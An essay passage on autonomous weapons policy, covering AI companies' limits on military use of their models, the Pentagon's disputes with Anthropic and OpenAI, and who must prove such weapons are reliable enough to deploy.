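Some AI companies have set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that without proper oversight the weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. He was appealing to the comparative standard, although he cited no trial of either the models or the troops.

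The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Around the same time, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and announced that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower and ruled this out only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to attack without a person's approval, that wording alone might not exclude much. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so a drone that lost its radio link could not use them.

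In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. A company can also restrict only the models it controls. An army can download an open model and install it on a drone without asking anyone. Small open models did very badly when Li and colleagues tested them on the laws of war.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. For example, a drone might complete 500 trials without a wrongful attack. Its true rate of wrongful attacks could still be anywhere from zero to almost 6 in every 1,000 engagements. If soldiers wrongly attack once in 1,000 engagements, the trials can't show whether the drone is better or worse than they are. The army could then use the drone if critics had to prove it was worse, but not if the army had to prove it was at least as good.

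| Response to the missing proof | Who favours it | What someone has to show | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the places and targets | ICRC, for attacks on objects | That the weapon works on these targets in this setting | The army that wants to use it |
| Keep a human decision | Anthropic, for now | That the person really checks | The army, though few rules demand it |
| Forbid attacks on people | ICRC | That states should lift the ban | Whoever wants to lift it |
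| Accept the risk under existing law | Russia | That an attack was unlawful | Mostly investigators and prosecutors, afterwards |

Limiting where a weapon can be used and what it can attack makes the proof manageable. An army can test whether a missile can distinguish warships from ferries in one stretch of sea, and would need new evidence before using it in a harbour. But commanders may be tempted to stretch the limits in an emergency, when there is no time for more trials. The Pentagon's waiver for urgent military need creates the same temptation.

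When a person approves every attack, an army may feel no need to measure the machine's errors, because human approval looks safe, and it may not measure the person's errors either. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and an Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each name. An army could test such reviews by adding known false targets to the queue, as airports project images of weapons onto baggage scans to check the screeners. If reviewers approved 40 of 50 false targets, the review would catch only a fifth of the mistakes. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 recommendations were mistaken, about 80 wrongful attacks would go ahead.

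A ban on robots attacking people places a very heavy burden of proof on the robots' advocates, who would need both better test results and the agreement of states to change the treaty. Civilians would die because of the ban in the meantime if robots did behave better than soldiers, but the ban would also prevent deaths if the advocates were wrong, and those deaths could come quickly once thousands of drones carried the same fault. The ICRC proposal covers developing such weapons as well as using them, so negotiators would need to make clear whether an army could still test how the software behaves by running it silently with no weapon attached.

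An army that accepts the risk must still take precautions, and a party to Additional Protocol I must still review the weapon. But the army judges its own evidence in private before the attack, and afterwards an outsider has to prove that something went wrong. In a war crimes trial, the prosecutor must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, often relying on records that only the army holds. The public still has not seen the Pentagon's findings about the school at Minab. People chose that target and knew what they had decided. If an autonomous weapon had chosen it, investigators would also have needed the weapon's records, and an army could have used a weapon that was not built to keep any.
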